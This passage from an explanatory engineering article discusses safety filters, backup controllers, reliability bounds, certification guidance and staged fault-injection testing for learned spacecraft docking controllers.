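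Dunlap and colleagues tested each network only under the conditions it had trained in, so their results don't show how much capability is lost by training with the filter and how much by flying with it.

The drone experiments described earlier applied a filter to a network that had trained without one. Dunlap and colleagues report that the network used 10 m/s less delta-v with the filter on, but no longer inspected every point. The speed limits had pushed it into a slightly closer orbit. Propellant figures are misleading if the spacecraft doesn't finish its task.

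A filter also cannot make a poor controller finish its task. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a simulated spacecraft had to dock on the far side of a target without entering a sphere five metres in radius. The paper calls its filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a spacecraft with a sufficiently poor control network can still miss the dock.

### Flying without the filter

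The pendulum experiment described earlier suggested that a network can come to depend on the filter it trained with. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers and tested them with the filter on and off. In the docking tasks, the craft had to come within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 metres a second. The table shows the share of successful dockings for networks that trained with a filter that switched to a backup controller. In some cases, the training also penalised the network each time the filter intervened.

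| Task and type of switch | Penalty in training | Success with switch on | Success with switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, simulates the backup's path | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, simulates the backup's path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Two dimensions, uses a formula | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions, uses a formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Three dimensions, simulates the backup's path | No | 50% | 44% |
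| Three dimensions, simulates the backup's path | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the worst case, success fell by almost two-thirds when the researchers turned the switch off. This dependence on the switch did not always develop. It varied with the random seed used in training, and the penalty made it less likely.

Networks can also dock successfully while flying unsafely. The networks in the third row docked almost as often without the switch, but on average they broke a safety limit in 155 of the 230 steps in a run. With a penalty, they broke one in about one of 703 steps. The safer networks took about three times as long, which is another drawback of cautious limits.

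Training with a filter can produce a better controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested controllers for a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a four-rotor drone. When the researchers disabled the filter and its penalty, the controllers had to send commands more often, and those for the cart and drone were also less accurate. For a spacecraft, a reasonable approach is to train with a filter, penalise the network each time the filter intervenes, and test the finished network with the filter off.

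### The break-even point

Suppose the learned controller saves the imaginary capsule 10 kilograms of propellant on a normal approach, compared with a conventional controller. If a false takeover interrupts the approach, the capsule saves nothing and wastes 5 kilograms. If q is the probability of a false takeover, the average saving in kilograms is

10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q

The learned controller saves propellant on average only when false takeovers interrupt fewer than two-thirds of approaches (q < 2/3).

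That calculation leaves out the extra equipment. If the additional channels weigh 4 kilograms and displace the same mass of cargo, the average gain falls to 6 − 15q, and the limit on false takeovers falls to 40 per cent. The saving also has to be measured with the safety filter on. For a six-tonne capsule with an exhaust speed of three kilometres a second, an extra 5 m/s of delta-v takes about 10 kilograms of propellant. A filter that required as much extra delta-v as the one in the inspection simulation would use up the whole saving.

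An average saving does not necessarily make the capsule lighter at launch. Because a takeover could happen on any flight, the capsule has to carry 5 kilograms more than the conventional controller would need. After a normal approach it has 15 kilograms left over, which helps only if the capsule can use them for something else.

A small chance of collision changes the sum much more. If we ignore the extra equipment and assume that false takeovers interrupt one approach in ten, the learned controller saves an average of 8.5 kilograms of propellant per approach. If a collision would destroy the six-tonne capsule, and we value a kilogram of capsule the same as a kilogram of propellant, an added collision risk of about one in 700 approaches cancels that saving. If the collision would also destroy a 400-tonne station, the limit falls to about one in 48,000. Both limits are far too high, because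 hardware is worth more than propellant and the calculation leaves out the crew's lives.

The same calculation supports wide safety margins near a station. If a larger margin raises false takeovers from 5 to 15 per cent of approaches, the average loss is 1.5 kilograms per approach. The larger margin is justified if it prevents even one collision with the station in 270,000 approaches.

### When an extra part makes things worse

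The switch that connects a backup can fail, just as a voter can. Suppose the learned controller alone would cause an average of 10 collisions in 10,000 approaches, and the backup prevents nine of them. Suppose also that the switch jams in 20 of those approaches, leaving the thrusters with no commands, and that half of these failures end in a collision. The switch then adds 10 collisions, bringing the total to 11, one more than without the backup.

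Designers can reduce this risk by making the switch connect the backup when the switch loses power, and by testing the switch before each approach. They also need to repeat the calculation when the learned controller improves. If the controller's collision risk fell to one in 10,000, adding a backup with the original switch would make the approach about ten times as dangerous.

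## How could anyone show that the arrangement is safe enough?

Whether a backup makes an approach safer depends on how often the learned controllers, the backup and the switch between them fail. Nobody knows these failure rates for a new spacecraft. Engineers can estimate them by testing, but the rarer a failure is, the longer they have to test before they see one.

### Why testing alone cannot do it

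A system that fails on average once in a billion hours runs for about 114,000 years between failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a system was this reliable, engineers would have to run it for three times as long without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

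For docking, the target could be a failure probability per approach instead of per hour. To reach 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials without a failure has to be about three divided by the target probability. Showing that the imaginary capsule fails in fewer than one docking in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 successful dockings in a row, or 750 years at four flights a year.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly that rate falls as programmers correct errors. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the one-in-a-billion target after 23 corrections. But the last of those errors would be so rare that testers would need an average of 340,000 years to find it. The trend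 is even less dependable for a neural network, because retraining changes many of its numbers at once and can introduce mistakes in situations it used to handle well.

Simulation is much faster. If 1,000 computers each simulated dockings at 1,000 times real speed, they would get through a billion hours in about six weeks. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. Suppose low sun dazzles the cameras in one real docking in 1,000, the networks always fail when this happens, and the simulator leaves it out. The true failure probability is then at least one in 1,000, however many simulated dockings succeed.

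A learned controller's test record holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and adding a module to the station can make part of that record out of date. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also says that high accuracy is not enough for aircraft, and that engineers have to establish a model's limits too. Zheng and colleagues add that a good score for one model does not show that the whole system will fail safely in new conditions.

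### A complex channel beside one that may be perfect

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Engineers can claim more for a pair of channels if one is simple enough that it may contain no design faults.

The idea came partly from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of errors, so it was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) asked how reliable engineers could claim such a pair to be if the simpler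 system was probably, but not certainly, perfect.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If B is perfect, the two cannot both fail. So

P(both fail) = p_B × P(both fail, given that B is imperfect)

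Both channels cannot fail more often than A alone fails, which gives

P(both fail) ≤ p_B × P(A fails, given that B is imperfect)

Whether B is imperfect depends on how engineers built it, and it does not change from one demand to the next. If we already know p_A, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on the next demand. The last term is therefore just p_A, and

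P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

Multiplying two channels' failure rates can understate how often the pair fails, because some situations are hard for both channels, as Eckhardt and Lee's model shows. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B on one in 100, B's failures could include every demand on which A fails, and the pair would then fail as often as A alone. The bound for a possibly perfect channel already allows for this, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

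For the capsule, A would be the learned controllers with their voter, B would be the monitor, switch and backup controller, and each approach would count as a demand. Engineers would need about 3,000 failure-free dockings to support the figure for A, instead of the 300,000 needed to show one failure in 100,000 directly. They would still have to simulate most of the 3,000.

The one-in-100,000 figure is also an average over two different possibilities. B has a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, in which case the capsule never has this kind of collision. The other 1 per cent is the chance that B is imperfect, and then the risk could be as high as one in 1,000 on every approach. So the chance that the capsule ever has such a collision stays below 1 per cent, even if it flies for decades.

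### What the calculation assumes

"Perfect" here means free of critical failures, so B may still depart from its written requirements in harmless ways. But engineers must identify the critical failures correctly, because even a perfect program doesn't protect against a danger that nobody listed.

The claim also covers everything B depends on, including its sensors and wiring. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which software failed to reject false spikes in sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, although other flight-control software on Airbus aircraft did. The capsule's backup would have a similar weakness if it used the same rangefinder as the networks.

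The calculation leaves out hardware failures, so engineers have to add those separately. They also have to keep any equipment that coordinates the channels to a minimum, since its failure could defeat both channels.

The figure of one in 100 is harder to justify. Littlewood and Rushby suggest several kinds of evidence, including a precise specification, strong reasons to believe that it captures the critical dangers, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* also uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems. In a simple version of this approach, if a developer has built k similar systems and none has ever shown a fault, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one has a fault is 1/(k + 2). An estimate of one in 100 then requires 98 earlier systems without a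 fault. No spacecraft developer has that many backup controllers, so the figure would have to rest mainly on the proof and the reviews.

The estimates of p_A and p_B are also uncertain, usually for related reasons. Suppose an assessor thinks the development team is equally likely to have been careful or careless. A careful team would give p_A = 0.0002 and p_B = 0.002, and a careless one 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still one in 1,000 and one in 100, but the average of the products is 1.6 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, because when one channel is worse than expected, the other tends to be too.

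The assessor may also suspect that both teams misunderstood the same danger. If the chance of a misunderstanding that makes both channels fail is one in 50,000 per approach, the total rises to about three in 100,000, and improving either channel separately cannot bring it below two in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can calculate a cautious bound from estimates of only three quantities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study the same problem for a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

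### When the simple channel acts wrongly

The bound covers only cases in which neither channel acts when it should. Littlewood and Rushby warn that letting either channel act alone can make unwanted actions more common, so they analyse such actions separately. One example would be the capsule backing away after the docking latches have caught.

Suppose that an imperfect backup would do this once in 200 approaches, and a perfect one never would. If there is a one-in-100 chance that the backup is imperfect, the risk is five in 100,000 approaches, which is five times the bound on both channels failing to prevent a collision. A safety argument based only on that bound would miss most of the danger. The proof therefore also has to show that the backup does not act when it shouldn't.

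### What current rules accept

No single set of rules covers how to certify a spacecraft with learned controllers. The most developed guidance comes from aviation, and much of it was unfinished in late 2026.

American military aircraft have to meet the airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, which assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) studied whether a neural network with a safety filter could satisfy two sections of the handbook. They found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the handbook's methods, and proposed to meet them with an assurance argument, which is a tree of claims with the main safety claim at the top. Engineers divide each claim into smaller ones until they can support every one with evidence.

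For the capsule, the main claim might be that the thrusters never receive a command that would take the capsule out of the safe set. Supporting claims would be that the list of limits is right, that the model of the capsule's motion is accurate, and that the filter's mathematics is correct. None of these claims requires the network to be right. The evidence for them would include expert reviews, more detailed simulations and a table of the largest expected disturbances.

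The argument fully satisfied the criterion about verifying how the system's functions fit together. It only partly satisfied the other criterion, which is to eliminate the software's contribution to hazards, because a filter covers only the hazards that its limits rule out. Rowanhill and colleagues studied an abstract design rather than a particular aircraft, so an airworthiness authority could still reject the argument for a real aircraft.

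ASTM International, a standards organisation, revised its standard practice for runtime assurance, F3269, in 2021. The standard lets developers treat a complex function as untrusted and surround it with monitors and recovery functions, much like a Simplex architecture. A spacecraft developer could follow the method, although it was written for aircraft.

In Europe, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a new issue of its concept paper on AI. The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent, both relevant to the capsule. The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are at an earlier stage. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI rules and that a second proposal would follow for particular areas of aviation.

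SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, would set out how developers should build and check aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. According to *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), the committee hopes that regulators will accept the standard as a way of complying with their rules. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December.

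The standard may not help much with controllers like InnoCube's, even after it is published, because they learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Pai explains that the first issue covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only when training finishes before use. EUROCAE plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

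The European Cooperation for Space Standardization published a handbook on machine learning for spacecraft in 2024. Like its other handbooks, it gives advice, not the requirements found in the organization's standards.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, reviewed guidance from aviation, space and nuclear power and concluded that the documents are "not one certification regime". They see agreement on some principles, such as an independent check on a learned component's actions and a human who can override that component. Their company benefits from that reading because it sells a system based on those principles, but the principles also match the arguments for runtime assurance.

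### Testing in stages

Sometimes nobody trusts new spacecraft software enough to test it in orbit until it has already been tested there. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) proposes to solve this problem with a series of increasingly realistic tests.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
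|---|---|---|
| Simulation with textbook equations | Poor performance and rare failures, over thousands of runs | Effects that the equations leave out |
| Simulation with detailed models | Interactions between systems, such as wheels reaching their limits | Errors in the models, or delays in the flight computer |
| Flight processor connected to a simulator | Whether the controller runs on time and exchanges data correctly | How real sensors and actuators respond |
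| Flight hardware connected to a simulator | How the control electronics and actuators carry out commands | How the whole craft moves in space |
| Robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion | Effects of real camera images, noise and delays | Exact motion in orbit |
| Flight | How everything works together | What happens in conditions the flight did not meet |

At every stage, the controller's commands affect the readings it receives next. Traditional processor tests often replay recorded data, which can show that a program runs but not where its decisions would take the spacecraft.

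Hobbs and colleagues applied the framework to a neural network on a small satellite, apparently the one that AFRL announced in July 2026. The network chose where the satellite should point, and the conventional control system turned it there. The satellite had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in how the software calculated the pointing commands, and that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

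These tests were useful for finding mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how often the network fails. Eight tests without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure probability was below about 31 per cent.

In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached, and the satellite's attitude usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulations. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because they ran the simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison shows that the models were good, but the team could not have made the same prediction before the flight.

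The team skipped the robot stage because its network did not use a camera. The capsule's designers would need that stage, since their networks steer by camera. They could mount a camera on a robotic arm, move it towards a model of the docking port and shine a lamp from behind to imitate low sun. Scaling also makes this a severe test of how well the networks tolerate noise, because an error of one centimetre becomes ten metres if a metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space.

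The flight also tested a watchdog that predicted the network's performance. The watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its 30-degree target after about 1,250 seconds because it had to avoid the Sun. Nearly six minutes of warning would be ample for most takeovers. But this kind of conflict between two goals also occurred in the watchdog's training simulations, so the result does not show that it would detect an unfamiliar situation. Hobbs and colleagues leave the results for the guardrails, which would have to intervene, to a later paper.

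### Testing the safeguards

A normal flight may never use the backup, so engineers have to test it by causing failures deliberately, which is called fault injection. Hobbs and colleagues recommend doing this with faulty sensors and actuators in tests on flight hardware, but they had not yet done so when they wrote.

To test the capsule, engineers could freeze a rangefinder's reading, delay a computer's messages, or hold a thruster valve open. They could also show all three networks the same set of glare-filled pictures and count how often the majority is wrong. This would measure how often the networks fail together, which testing each network alone cannot do.

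The most direct test of the safeguards replaces the networks with a program that always accelerates towards the station, which the monitor and backup should stop. Random commands would test other cases. Each part also needs tests of its own:

- **Voter.** Each of three channels can be right, wrong, silent, late, or send different values to different computers. That makes 125 combinations, or 500 across four phases of flight, and an automated test could run them all.
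- **Monitor.** Engineers should start the capsule just inside and just outside the safe set, with the largest expected sensor errors, and count both missed and false takeovers.
- **Switch.** If it operates once a minute on a test bench, 3,000 operations take 50 hours. With no failures, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 operations. Some of the tests should take place in the heat, cold and vibration of flight.
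- **Takeover and return.** Engineers need to measure the whole delay from a bad command to the start of braking, since each part can meet its own deadline while the total is too long. They also need to check that control does not pass back and forth.

If engineers inject 300 faults and the safeguards catch every one, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the safeguards catch at least 99 per cent of faults of the same kinds, occurring in the same proportions. The tests don't measure how well the safeguards catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to inject.

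Many of these results remain valid when engineers retrain the networks, if the voter, monitor, switch and backup stay the same and the networks send their commands in the same form. Engineers do have to repeat the tests of the networks, including tests of how often they fail together.
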